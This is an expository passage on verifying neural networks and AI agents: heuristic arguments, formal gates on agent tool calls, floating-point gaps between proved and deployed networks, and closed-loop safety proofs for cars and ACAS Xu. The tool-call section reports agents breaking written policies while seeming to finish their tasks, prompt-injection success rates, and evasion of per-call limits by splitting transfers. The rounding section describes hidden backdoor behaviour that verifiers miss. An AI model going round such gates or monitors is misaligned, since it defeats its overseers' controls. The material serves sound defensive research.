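Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case assumptions about noise with typical-case ones. The Alignment Research Center, which funded their project, has been developing this idea as "heuristic arguments". In a heuristic argument, researchers estimate a quantity by assuming that things are independent unless they know of a connection between them, and they revise the estimate when they find one.

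The earlier network with h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁) shows how a heuristic argument works. If the inputs are random, each ReLU is on half the time. If we assume the two are independent, we estimate that both are on a quarter of the time. Once we account for the fact that one ReLU's input is always the negative of the other's, the estimate drops to zero, because they are never on together. A proof could not have given the wrong answer of a quarter at any step. But a heuristic argument always gives some estimate, even where noise would make a proved bound useless.

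Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) report the Center's latest results in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. An MLP is a plain layered network without attention. They calculate the approximate distribution of the values in each layer from the distribution in the layer before, using averages, variances and higher-order statistics, without running inputs through the network. For wide enough networks, this method estimates the average output to a given accuracy with much less computation than random sampling.

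The method does particularly well on rare events. A tester has to run about a billion inputs to see an event that happens once in a billion, but a calculation from the distribution doesn't require an example of it. Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train networks. They hope this will lead to models with a much lower risk of catastrophic failure.

The networks in these experiments had random weights and random inputs. This favours the assumption of independence, because training creates dependencies between weights. In a trained model, an unnoticed dependency might be the dangerous one, and the estimate would then be too low without any warning. Nobody has yet shown that the approach works on a trained language model.

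### Proving the output instead of the model

These limits don't matter when the theorem is about something the model has written, such as a sorting program that comes with a proof that it meets a person's specification. Because the theorem is about the program and not the model, the model's size and any intent to deceive are irrelevant. This leaves the familiar risk of a bug in the proof checker's kernel or a gap in the specification.

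This approach already works at a far larger scale than verification of networks does, as shown by AlphaProof Code's proofs about Signal and Claude's proofs about fuzzing harnesses. In *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, Lorica (2026) calls verification a key challenge now that code is easy to generate.

A proof guarantees only what the specification covers. If the specification for a password checker requires only correct answers, the program can be proved correct and still take longer when the first letters are right, which helps an attacker guess the rest. A language model can attach a proof to a sorting program, but most of what people ask of it, such as advice on whether to change jobs, has no formal specification to prove an answer against.

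### Rules for tool calls

Several systems from 2025 and 2026 enforce formal rules about an agent's tool calls by checking each call before it runs. In *ActGov* (2026), the language model proposes a call, and the system reduces the call and the relevant history to a fixed set of records. A policy then returns "allow" or "deny", and the tool runs only if the answer is "allow". The policy is ordinary code, so text that manipulates the language model does not change how the policy decides.

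Policies can contain mistakes too, but they are small enough to prove things about. Suppose that a policy keeps one flag, which starts as "clean". Reading a confidential file sets it to "exposed", and nothing sets it back. The policy allows external messages only while the flag is "clean". The theorem is that no external message ever follows the reading of a confidential file, and the proof is by induction on the number of calls:

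1. Before the first call, the agent has read nothing, so the claim holds.
2. Suppose that the claim holds so far, and that the flag is "exposed" if the agent has read a confidential file. If the next call reads such a file, the flag becomes "exposed". If it sends an external message, the flag must be "clean", so the agent has read no confidential file. Any other call changes nothing relevant.

The claim therefore holds after any number of calls, whatever the agent tries. *Tether* (2026) automates proofs of this form. A user states what must never happen, and a language model either writes an induction proof for Lean to check or proposes a sequence of calls that breaks the rule.

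Agents without such gates often break rules. *NOMOS* (2026) reports that when a 26-billion-parameter agent made calls that changed something, at least 36.8% of them violated the written policy, often while the agent appeared to complete its task. Attackers who planted instructions in the data that the agent read succeeded in 35–47% of attempts on banking tasks, and in 7–70% across four groups of tasks. A correct gate would eliminate violations of the rules it encodes. Researchers would still have to check whether it encodes the right rules and measure how many legitimate calls it blocks.

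Encoding the right rules takes work. *NOMOS* translates written policies into gates automatically so that people don't have to write and maintain each one by hand. The 36.8% figure depends on how one reads a clause about asking the customer for confirmation. It is based on the more permissive reading, and there are more violations under a stricter one.

The gate also depends on its inputs. In *VeriGuard* (2025), the policy is verified code, but a language model reads the agent's data and fills in the policy's arguments. Suppose the policy allows a payment only if the argument "approved by manager" is true. If a forged email leads the language model to fill in "true", the payment goes through even though every theorem about the policy still holds, just as the valve theorems held when the thermometer stuck.

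Agents can also cause harm through a series of calls that are each allowed. If a rule limits each transfer to $1,000, an agent can move $18,000 in twenty transfers of $900. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) points out that most existing defences judge each call or prompt separately, and proposes monitors that check whole sequences. Such a monitor could limit the daily total. These rules require reliable records of where each piece of data came from, and someone has to anticipate the harmful sequence. An agent could still get around both limits by spreading its transfers over a month.

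Gates help least when the harm comes from what a message says. A policy can control whom an agent writes to and which files it attaches, but whether a message misleads its reader depends on concepts, such as deception, that nobody can yet define formally outside small models. If an agent persuades a customer to move their savings into a fraudulent scheme, the customer makes the transfer, so the gate checks only the message, which the policy permits.

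## How the running network differs from the proved one

A theorem about a network concerns the function that its weights and operations define in exact arithmetic. The network people use is an exported, compiled and installed program, running on a chip that rounds most of its results. Each of these steps can change the function slightly, and the theorem doesn't cover the changed version.

### From the trained file to the chip

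The first step is usually to export the network from PyTorch to ONNX. Some exporters run the network once and record the operations it performs. George and colleagues point out that this can miss branches in the program. Suppose an engineer adds a rule that opens the boiler's valve fully whenever the temperature reading is missing. If the exporter records a run with a normal reading, the exported file won't contain the rule, and a verifier that reads the file will analyse a different network from the one the engineer wrote.

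Preprocessing code turns raw data into the network's inputs. The car's camera produces brightness levels from 0 to 255, while the robustness theorem covers inputs from 0 to 1. If the installed program doesn't divide by 255, nearly every image lies outside the set that the theorem covers. The program doesn't crash, because the network still receives the correct number of inputs, three million.

Quantisation means storing the weights with fewer bits, which saves memory and time. Suppose the weights can only be multiples of 0.3. The valve network f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) multiplies the output of each ReLU by a weight of size 1, and rounding shrinks both weights to size 0.9. The valve then never opens more than nine-tenths of the way, so the theorem that it opens fully whenever x is at least 1 does not hold for the installed network.

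Fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples, changes the weights too. Retraining the valve network made its old theorem false, but a looser theorem can cover a range of weights at once. Let w be the size of the weight on the second ReLU, which was originally 1. For x between 1 and 2, the output is

x − w(x − 1) = 1 + (1 − w)(x − 1)

so if w stays within 0.05 of 1, the output stays between 0.95 and 1.05. Engineers who can tolerate that range need no new proof. In a large network, though, fine-tuning changes many weights at once, and later layers can amplify the effects of earlier changes. Developers also fine-tune a network because they want it to behave differently, so they can't expect an old theorem about its behaviour to hold.

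A compiler then turns the network into machine instructions. It may merge layers or switch to a faster algorithm that gives the same answer in exact arithmetic. Parallel hardware splits long sums into pieces, adds the pieces at the same time and combines the subtotals. These steps can change the network's output only because computers round numbers.

### Rounding and the order of additions

A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. Near 100,000,000 the available numbers are 8 apart, so 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000. This makes the order of operations matter:

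(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

A network adds up thousands of products at a time, and the ONNX format doesn't fix the order. Two machines can therefore run the same file on the same input and get different outputs.

Rounding can break even the theorems about the valve. For x of 1 or more, f(x) = x − (x − 1), which is exactly 1. In 32-bit arithmetic this remains true up to x = 16,777,216, above which the available numbers are 2 apart. At the next reading, 16,777,218, x − 1 lies halfway between two available numbers. The usual rule rounds it down, so the output is 2. At the reading after that, 16,777,220, the rule rounds x − 1 up, so the output is 0 and the valve shuts.

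No boiler gets that hot, but formats with fewer digits fail much sooner:

| Format | Significant binary digits | Output is right up to x = |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 24 | 16,777,216 |
| 16-bit (float16) | 11 | 2,048 |
| 16-bit (bfloat16) | 8 | 256 |
| 8-bit (a common version) | 4 | 16 |

The reading x is in units of ten degrees. If a chip rounded every result to this 8-bit format, the valve would shut when the boiler was 200 degrees above its target.

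### Robustness verdicts that rounding broke

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that rounding error can make a verifier's answer wrong. They trained two image classifiers and checked them with MIPVerify, a verifier that is complete in principle. They took images that MIPVerify had declared robust and darkened them until it was about to stop declaring them robust. Then they searched within the permitted distance for an altered image that the running network labelled differently. They tried 64 images on each of five PyTorch implementations and succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. Of those 82 successes, 32 were on an implementation that is faster but has more rounding error.

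Jia and Rinard chose images at the very edge of robustness, so their success rate is not the failure rate for ordinary images. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, looked for failures among ordinary test images at the usual distances. The certificates came from a program that other researchers had proved correct for exact arithmetic. Murray found no false certificates on three normally trained networks. Manino and colleagues also found few discrepancies. They translated 208 competition questions with known counterexamples into C code, and the counterexamples carried over for all but two.

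The risk is greater if someone tampers with the weights. Murray added large constants that cancel in exact arithmetic, much as 100,000,000 does above, but leave rounding errors. The altered digit classifier still labelled 98.33% of test images correctly, and the certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 images. Murray found that at least 24 of these approvals were false. For a classifier of CIFAR-10 photographs, at least 370 approvals were false, or 7.9% of the total approved.

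Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks with hidden behaviour that depends on the number format or the order of additions. One of them, running in PyTorch on a graphics processor, labelled 98.11% of images correctly when it processed them in batches of ten, but only 0.11% when it processed them one at a time. All eight verifiers they tested missed the hidden behaviour in at least two of the networks. They conclude that a verifier can be sound over the real numbers and still be unsound for the deployed network. This matters most to a buyer who relies on a verifier to check weights from an untrusted supplier. Rounding is a smaller risk for developers who trained their own network, at least with 32-bit numbers.

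### The same language model on different machines

Language models often run in bfloat16, where rounding errors can change the output even without an attacker. A model writes one token at a time, so when two candidates for the next token are nearly tied, a rounding error can swap their order and change the rest of the answer.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters in 12 settings, which differed in the type and number of graphics processors and in the batch size. They always took the most likely token, so token selection added no randomness. In one case, "know" was more likely than "have" in one run (49.75% to 43.91%), but "have" was more likely in another (46.65% to 46.64%). One model's score on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation across the settings of about 9 percentage points in bfloat16, or about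 three of the 30 questions, and zero in 32-bit arithmetic. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation was 1.04 points in bfloat16 and 0.12 in 32-bit arithmetic, so the higher precision greatly reduced the variation but did not always eliminate it.

The same prompt can get different answers even from the same service. Willison (2025) quotes an analysis by Thinking Machines Lab, which found that the main cause is the changing load on the servers. The load determines how many requests the service processes in one batch, and batch size can change the order of the arithmetic. A theorem about which token a model ranks first would have to hold for all these variations in the arithmetic, which is impossible when the leading tokens are 0.01 points apart.

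### Verifying the code itself

One response is to verify the program instead of the idealised network. C code specifies the number format and the order of operations, and general-purpose C verifiers can account for both.

Manino and colleagues tested eight such tools on 912 pieces of network code, from single activation functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters. They knew the expected answers in advance, and about half the properties were true. Each tool had 15 minutes of processor time and 15 gigabytes of memory per question.

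| Tool | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 10 | 853 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 864 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 903 |

On average the tools were right on 11% of the questions and wrong on 3%. Most of the wrong answers were false alarms, but PeSCo declared ten unsafe programs safe. Size was the main obstacle. The average tool solved 42% of the questions about single layers but just 3% of those about networks trained for control tasks, which have only a few hundred neurons. Progress since then has been uneven. The 2025 version of ESBMC answered 231 questions correctly and ten wrongly. The 2026 version made no errors but answered 114 correctly.

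### What the remedies cost

Network verifiers can allow for rounding with less effort by using the standard technique, outward rounding, which rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up. For (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000, the first step gives a range from 100,000,000 to 100,000,008, and the final range is 0 to 8. This contains both the exact answer, 1, and the computer's answer, 0. But if the verifier subtracts first, no step needs rounding and its range is just 1, which misses the 0 that a computer adding first would return. Szász and colleagues prove that outward rounding can fail this way whenever the verifier doesn't know the computer's order of operations, and they suspect that finding the worst order is computationally hard in general.

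A limit on the total error avoids this problem because it can cover every order of addition, though it gives a looser range. Adding three numbers takes two roundings, and each adds an error of at most about 1/2²⁴ of the sum of the numbers' absolute values. Here the limit is 2 × 200,000,001 / 2²⁴, or about 24, so any order gives a result within 24 of the exact answer.

Murray uses limits of this kind to certify robustness. An image passes if, for every other label,

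m > L × ε + E

where m is the lead of the top label over the other one, L is the most that this lead can change per unit of change in the image, ε is the permitted distance, and E is a limit on the rounding errors for both the original and the altered image. The new check rejected every known false certificate. On handwritten digits it cost almost nothing, as the share of certified images fell from 95.74% to 95.50%. On CIFAR-10 the share fell from 46.12% to 18.90%, though measuring the network's behaviour in 64-bit arithmetic brought it back up to 32.95%. With 16-bit numbers the method certified nothing. Murray checked the theory in Rocq, but the program that issues the certificates is unverified Python.

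Integer arithmetic avoids this problem because adding integers involves no rounding. Every order of addition gives the same result, as long as the totals don't overflow. A proof about a network that already uses integers therefore matches what the chip computes much more closely. Quantising a network before the proof can help for this reason, although quantising it afterwards is harmful. Developers still have to make the coarser network accurate enough, and Jia and Rinard noted in 2020 that researchers had studied robust training much less for such networks.

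A verified compiler such as CompCert comes with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the C source requires. It could extend a theorem about a network's C code to the machine code, if verifiers could prove such theorems for networks of useful size. Large networks also run mostly on graphics processors, through libraries of hand-tuned routines. TorchLean keeps these fast routines and states its assumptions about them explicitly, which gives testers a definite list of things to check, but confidence that the theorem applies to the running network then depends on how good the tests are.

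A user can also check that a remote machine ran roughly the right computation. *TAO* (2025) accepts a result if it lies within a tolerance set for each operation, instead of requiring identical bits, and traces any dispute to a single operation. Suppose the tolerances guarantee each final score to within 0.001. If a theorem puts the right label ahead by more than 0.002, the label is right in every accepted run. However, some of TAO's tolerances come from measurements, so the combined guarantee is partly empirical. Forcing every machine to produce identical bits would be simpler to reason about, but *TAO* notes that this considerably reduces performance and takes considerable engineering work.

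### A proved program under test

Lean-zip, the verified version of zlib, shows how small these gaps can be for ordinary software. AI agents wrote it in Lean and proved that, for any data under one gigabyte, compressing and then decompressing returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a 2026 attempt to break it. The tester removed the theorems and documentation so that the Claude agent running the test wouldn't learn that the code was verified and give up. Over about 19 hours, 16 fuzzers ran the program 105,823,818 times.

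They found no memory errors in the verified code but found two bugs elsewhere. One was the buffer overflow in the Lean runtime. When a program requests n bytes of memory, the runtime adds 24 bytes for its own records. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the total wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserves only 23 bytes, and the program writes past the end. The theorem assumes that the runtime works, so it doesn't rule out this overflow.

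The other bug was in the part of lean-zip that opens archive files. A 156-byte file can list the size of its contents as several billion gigabytes, and lean-zip tried to allocate that much memory without checking the figure, then crashed. Nobody had proved anything about this part of the program.

The same pattern appeared in 2011, when researchers tested CompCert and found bugs in its unverified front end but none in its verified passes. Both results are good evidence that proofs work where people apply them. A network's equivalent of the Lean runtime is much larger, because it includes the framework, the exporter, the compiler and the graphics routines.

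### Fetzer's argument

The philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988) that no amount of such work could produce a proof about a running program:

1. A program is a text, and rules for an abstract machine define what its instructions do. The rules serve as axioms, so people can prove theorems about the text.
2. When the program runs on a computer, it causes physical events. Whether a particular chip follows the rules is a fact about that chip.
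3. People can only learn such facts by observation, which never makes them certain.
4. Therefore no proof can guarantee what will happen when the program runs.

Einstein had made the same distinction between pure geometry and the geometry of solid bodies. Fetzer's paper caused an angry exchange in *Communications of the ACM*, which had published it. Ten computer scientists replied that the point was correct but obvious, and that it didn't make verification useless. The logician Jon Barwise saw it as a case of the gap between a mathematical model and the thing it describes, which exists throughout applied mathematics.

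Researchers at the company Computational Logic gave a more practical answer in 1989, when they published proofs for a compiler, an assembler and the design of the processor beneath them. Someone who accepts those proofs no longer needs to trust the compiler, but still has to trust that the manufactured chip matches its design. Fetzer was right that a proof can't provide certainty about physical hardware, but a proof can still add to testing by changing what people have to test. Evidence that a chip adds correctly supports every theorem that relies on addition, whereas a test of one program on one input supports little else.

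For networks, most of the gaps arise well before the network reaches the hardware, and engineering can close many of them. A team can verify the exported file instead of the original, include the preprocessing in the function it verifies, and have the device compare a digital fingerprint of its weights with the one in the theorem. That comparison would also catch later fine-tuning. For small networks, using integer arithmetic or allowing for rounding error in the proof can close the gap caused by the number format.

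Large language models are much further from this. Murray's limits become useless once a sum has as many terms as the inverse of the rounding error, which is 256 in bfloat16, and language models add up thousands of terms. Many chips add 16-bit products in 32-bit arithmetic, which should help a great deal, but Murray leaves the analysis of such chips to future work.

Physical faults can alter the running network even if its software matches the theorem perfectly. A stray particle can flip a bit in memory and change a weight after the device has checked the network's fingerprint. Error-correcting memory repairs most such flips, and the only way to find out how many it misses is to measure.

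## Proofs about a network controlling a physical system

Even if a network runs exactly as its theorem describes, a car it controls can crash, because crashes also depend on the car's brakes, its tyres and the road. To prove that the car never hits anything, engineers need an environment model, which describes how the car moves in response to each command. They also need a safe set, which contains the combinations of speed and position from which the car can still avoid a crash. They then need to prove that no step leads out of the safe set. The network and its environment form a closed loop, because each command changes the car's speed and position, which become the network's next inputs.

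### A car that can always stop

Suppose that a car is d metres from a stationary obstacle and approaches it at v metres per second. Braking reduces its speed by b metres per second every second. It stops after v/b seconds at an average speed of v/2, so it covers v²/(2b) metres. It can therefore stop in time if

v² ≤ 2bd

This condition defines the safe set. Requiring only that d be positive would be too weak, because a car one metre from a wall and moving toward it at 20 metres per second hasn't crashed yet but certainly will.

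Every T seconds, a network chooses whether to brake or to accelerate at A metres per second squared. Engineers place a monitor between the network and the engine. The monitor permits acceleration only if

(v + AT)² ≤ 2b(d − vT − AT²/2)

and otherwise applies the brakes. The left side is the square of the car's speed after T seconds of acceleration, and the bracket is the distance it would have left. The monitor therefore tests whether the car could accelerate now, brake at the next opportunity and still stop in time.

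With b = 5, A = 2, T = 0.1 and v = 20, one step of acceleration raises the speed to 20.2 and covers 2.01 metres. At d = 45 the two sides are 408 and 430, so the monitor permits the acceleration. At d = 42 they are 408 and 400, so the monitor brakes.

The proof that the car never hits the obstacle is by induction on the number of steps:

1. The car starts in the safe set, by assumption.
2. Suppose it is in the safe set and the monitor permits acceleration. The monitor's test is the safe-set condition for the end of the step, so the car is still in the safe set then. It was also in the safe set throughout the step, because acceleration raises v while d falls, which makes the end of the step the worst moment.
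3. Suppose instead that the car brakes for t seconds. Then v² falls by 2bvt − b²t². The distance falls by vt − bt²/2, so 2bd falls by exactly the same amount, and the condition still holds.

The theorem covers any number of steps and uses no facts about the network, so the monitor provides the same safety guarantee for a network with a trillion parameters as for one that always outputs the command to accelerate.

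The proof does use b. Suppose the road is wet and b is really 4 metres per second squared. At 20 metres per second, the car needs 50 metres to stop, even if it brakes at once. The monitor still assumes b = 5, so at d = 45 it permits another step of acceleration. If nobody steers away, the car hits the obstacle at about 8 metres per second. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't apply to this car because it assumes braking at 5 metres per second squared.

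Engineers could set b = 4 in the monitor. At 20 metres per second, it would block acceleration within 53 metres of the obstacle instead of 43. To cover ice with b = 1, it would have to block acceleration within 206 metres, even on a dry road. A theorem that covers more kinds of weather therefore makes the car less useful in good weather, unless the car can reliably detect the conditions.

### Invariants, barrier certificates and reachable sets

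The condition v² ≤ 2bd is an invariant, meaning that if it holds at the start, it holds at every later step. Invariants give guarantees without a time limit, but finding one can take ingenuity. The statement "the car has not crashed" is true throughout every safe journey, but induction can't prove it from one step to the next, as the example of the car one metre from the wall shows.

A barrier certificate expresses an invariant as a function B of the system's state. B must be zero or less at every starting state and positive at every crash state, and it must never go from zero or less to positive. These conditions ensure that no path leads from a starting state to a crash. For the car, B = v² − 2bd works. In a crash, d is 0 and v is positive, so B is positive. Braking leaves B unchanged, and the monitor blocks any acceleration that would make it positive.

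For complicated systems, researchers sometimes train a second network to serve as B. This can produce a barrier that nobody would have thought of, but researchers then have to prove that this network meets the three conditions. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026) object in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* that the central part of such a safety argument is itself an unverified network.

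Reachability analysis can show that a system is safe without an invariant. A program takes the set of possible starting states and calculates a set that contains every state the system could be in after one step, then two steps, and so on. If none of these sets contains a crash, the system is safe for the number of steps calculated.

The sets tend to grow. Suppose the car's speed is between 19 and 21, and the program can't determine whether the network will accelerate or brake. A tenth of a second later, the speed could be anywhere from 18.5 to 21.2. If this uncertainty lasts a full second, the speed could be anywhere from 14 to 23. Daggitt and colleagues write that tools based on reachability rarely get beyond a few hundred steps. That may be enough to cover a parking manoeuvre, but not a car that has to stay safe for years.

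### ACAS Xu

Researchers tested Reluplex on collision-avoidance networks that show how much a proof can miss when it leaves out the environment. The designers of ACAS Xu had calculated the best advice for each situation in advance and stored it in a table of more than two gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. A prototype replaced the table with 45 networks that need less than three megabytes in total.

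The system picks one of the 45 networks according to its previous advice and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. The chosen network receives five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's direction and relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It then scores five options. One is "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed. The other four are a weak turn (1.5 degrees per second) and a strong turn (3 degrees per second) in each direction.

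Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to check ten properties:

| Situation | Required advice | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower | "Clear" scores better than a fixed limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 |
| Intruder distant and much slower | "Clear" is not the worst option | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 |
| Intruder close, straight ahead and approaching | Some turn | 42 | Proved for all |
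| Intruder close, straight ahead and moving away more slowly | Some turn | 42 | Proved for all |
| Intruder near, approaching from the left | Strong right | 1 | Proved |
| Intruder sufficiently far away | Clear | 1 | Proved |
| Large vertical separation | No strong turn | 1 | No answer |
| Large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left" | Clear or weak left | 1 | False |
| Intruder nearby, previous advice "weak right" | Strong left | 1 | Proved |
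| Intruder far away, in another network | Clear | 1 | Proved |

The 35 failures turned out to be acceptable. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so they may keep advising a turn when the intruder is already far away. The counterexample about vertical separation was a real fault, in which the network disagreed with the original table. Simulations had also revealed it, and the remedy was to retrain the network.

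Even the properties that hold do little to rule out collisions. In the exact version of the third property, the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, nearly head-on, and the two aircraft fly at no less than 980 and 960 feet per second. They will meet in under a second, and in that time a strong turn moves an aircraft about 20 feet sideways. If the two are at the same altitude, no turn can keep them 500 feet apart, so a near collision happens even though the network gives the required advice. Avoiding it depends on the advice the network gave half a minute earlier, which this property doesn't cover.

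Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to prove that the closed loop avoids collisions. Their environment model favoured the system by assuming perfect sensors, an aircraft that followed all advice immediately, and an intruder that flew straight at a constant speed. The two aircraft began each encounter more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) apart. An encounter counted as unsafe if they came within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation.

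Bak and Tran worked backwards from the unsafe states:

1. They divided the unsafe states into 1,267,200 small groups by position, speed, heading, previous advice and whether the aircraft were already at the same altitude.
2. For each group, they calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. They ran the networks on those earlier states and kept only the ones in which the networks would have given the advice that leads to the group.
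4. They repeated this until no states were left, which proves the group unreachable, or until the aircraft were more than ten miles apart, which means that an ordinary encounter can end in a near collision.

To keep step 3 finite, they rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid before feeding them to the networks. The method then only has to run the networks, so it works for any architecture with few inputs. The resulting proof applies to the system with rounding, but a near collision found by the method can be replayed on the original networks.

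The search usually found a failure in less than a minute, and the original networks failed in the replay too. In one encounter, the aircraft was slow and didn't get clear even though it began to turn as soon as the intruder came into range. In another, the intruder came from behind while the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path, and the networks steered it back into that path. A third encounter lasted 159 seconds. A few seconds before the end, the advice switched from weak left to strong right just as the intruder's direction passed from −180 to +180 degrees. These are the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range, and Bak and Tran suspect that this jump caused the failure.

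Safety was proved, with rounding, for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof required checking 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes. It failed for speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, and a near collision was found at 964 feet per second.

Random testing would have missed that case. The system's original evaluation used 1.5 million simulated encounters. Bak and Tran ran a hundred batches of that size in which the aircraft started at different altitudes and gradually lost their vertical separation. Only about one batch in 14 contained a near collision, and none of the near collisions involved an aircraft flying faster than 343 feet per second.

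These results concern an early prototype, so they don't show that later versions of ACAS Xu are unsafe. Some of the encounters might also be hard for any system to resolve, since a slow aircraft can't easily get out of the way of a fast one. That doesn't explain the case of the intruder from behind, where the aircraft would have been safer without advice. All ten properties that Katz and colleagues checked concern one piece of advice at one moment, so they can't rule out a turn into the intruder's path. Ruling that out requires the equations of motion, which determine where the turn leads.

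### Joining a network lemma to a system theorem

Running a network on every point of a grid is feasible with five inputs but not with fifty. Daggitt and colleagues instead work out what the system theorem needs from the network, prove that part with a network verifier, and prove the rest in a proof assistant. Their tool, Vehicle, connects the two. Write N for the network, S for the software around it, W for the environment model and Φ for the safety property of the whole system. The task is to find a property ψ of the network alone such that

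ψ(N) holds, and for every function f, ψ(f) implies Φ(W(S(f)))

Their main example is a car on a straight road in a crosswind. The road extends 3 units to either side of its centre. At each step the wind w changes by at most 1, and the sensor's reading of the car's position is off by at most 0.25. The network receives the new reading s′ and the previous reading s, and returns a change c in the car's sideways velocity v. Vehicle's lemma about the network is that whenever both readings lie between −3.25 and 3.25,

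|c + 2s′ − s| < 1.25

The environment model moves the car from position p to p′ = p + v + w′, where w′ is the new wind, and then changes the velocity to v′ = v + c. The car never leaves the road, because |p + v + w| < 2 is an invariant:

1. The wind changes by at most 1, so p′ is less than 3 units from the centre and the car is on the road. The new reading is therefore within 3.25, and the lemma applies.
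2. Since v + w′ = p′ − p, the new total p′ + v′ + w′ equals 2p′ − p + c. By the lemma, c differs from s − 2s′ by less than 1.25. The sensor errors make s − 2s′ differ from p − 2p′ by at most 0.75. The positions cancel, so the new total is again less than 2 in size.

Marabou proves the lemma for the trained network, and Vehicle translates it into the language of Agda, Rocq, Isabelle or Imandra. Daggitt and colleagues proved the road theorem in all four. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) had divided the problem similarly, but connected the two halves only with a pen-and-paper argument.

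The lemma enters the proof assistant as an axiom or an assumption, so the kernel doesn't check it. Users therefore have to trust Marabou, Vehicle's translation and the kernel. Daggitt and colleagues chose this design because they consider it impractical to represent realistic networks inside a proof assistant, as TorchLean tries to do. They expect that certificates from verifiers could later remove the need to trust Marabou.

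*Vehicle* (2024), an earlier paper on the tool, calls the windy road a toy scenario. The 2026 work adds a medical device that gives repeated doses of the antibiotic vancomycin. Its network sets each dose from the patient's drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The lemma is that the current concentration plus the peak from the new dose never exceeds a safe limit. The device gives each new dose only after the previous one has peaked. The concentration from earlier doses can then only decline, so the lemma implies that the total stays within the limit from then on. The Rocq proof is about 1,200 lines long.

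This theorem covers continuous time and any number of doses, which is more than reachability tools usually achieve. But it only rules out overdoses, so a network that always chose a dose of zero would satisfy it. It also models the body as a single container of blood. The Rocq part of the proof allows almost any rates of absorption and elimination, but Marabou checks the network only for particular rates, so the proof doesn't cover a patient who clears the drug more slowly than the rate checked.

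### Checking the model while the system runs

Some mistakes in an environment model show up in measurements. The braking model with b = 5 predicts that a car at 20 metres per second will slow to 19.5 after a tenth of a second of braking. On the wet road it slows only to 19.6. A program that compares the predicted and measured speeds can detect that the theorem no longer applies.

ModelPlex generates such programs automatically, with a proof that they are correct. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) explains that a safety proof applies to a real system only to the extent that the model is adequate. ModelPlex therefore produces monitors for both the controller's decisions, like the test in the braking example, and the physical model. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), which verifies a safety model for self-driving cars, describes the result as a proof that the computer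 finishes while the car is driving. Engineers prove in advance that every move the model allows is safe, and the monitor then checks that the model allows the move from one measured state to the next.

If the check fails, a fallback such as full braking takes over. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) shows that the monitor detects a violation at the earliest possible moment, so the fallback could still recover if the world behaved as the model describes from then on. That condition fails on the wet road. If the car first brakes 45 metres from the obstacle, the monitor detects the problem within a tenth of a second, but the car still needs 50 metres to stop. The check has to come earlier to be useful, for example through a short test of the brakes while the road ahead is clear.

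Like the boiler's valve, a monitor can fail because of a faulty sensor. Engineers can allow for error in the measured distance by subtracting the largest possible error from every reading, but they have to know how large that is.

### Why cameras are harder

The inputs of ACAS Xu are distances, angles and speeds, so "the intruder is straight ahead" is easy to write as a range of numbers. A car that measures d with a camera needs a lemma of a different kind:

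for every image x of an obstacle at distance d: |N(x) − d| ≤ 1

People state requirements about things like obstacles, but a verifier works on the network's input numbers, which often have no direct meaning. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* calls this problem the embedding gap. A few formulas convert one into the other for ACAS Xu, but nobody can define "pedestrian" or "image of an obstacle at distance d" in terms of a camera's three million brightness values, because the definition would have to account for the physics of light, lenses and every surface the car might meet.

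Engineers could replace the world with a renderer, a program that draws the scene for any given distance, and prove the lemma for every image it can draw. The theorem would then cover low sun or a dirty lens only if the renderer included them. They could also leave the camera out of the proof and assume a limit on its error, as the road theorem does with its limit of 0.25.

Someone then has to measure how often the assumption fails. If the camera's estimate is within a metre in 99.99% of images, then at ten images a second the assumption fails about once every 17 minutes on average. Failures also tend to cluster, since fog that spoils one image will probably spoil the next. A radar that measures distance directly avoids much of the problem. The network can still use the camera to choose a lane, while the monitor relies on the radar.

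### What aviation regulators ask for

Under DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, developers write requirements and trace the code back to them. DO-333, its supplement on formal methods, lets them use proofs as evidence that they have met some of the standard's objectives. The avionics company Collins Aerospace (2019) told its engineers that this could eliminate some testing, but not all.

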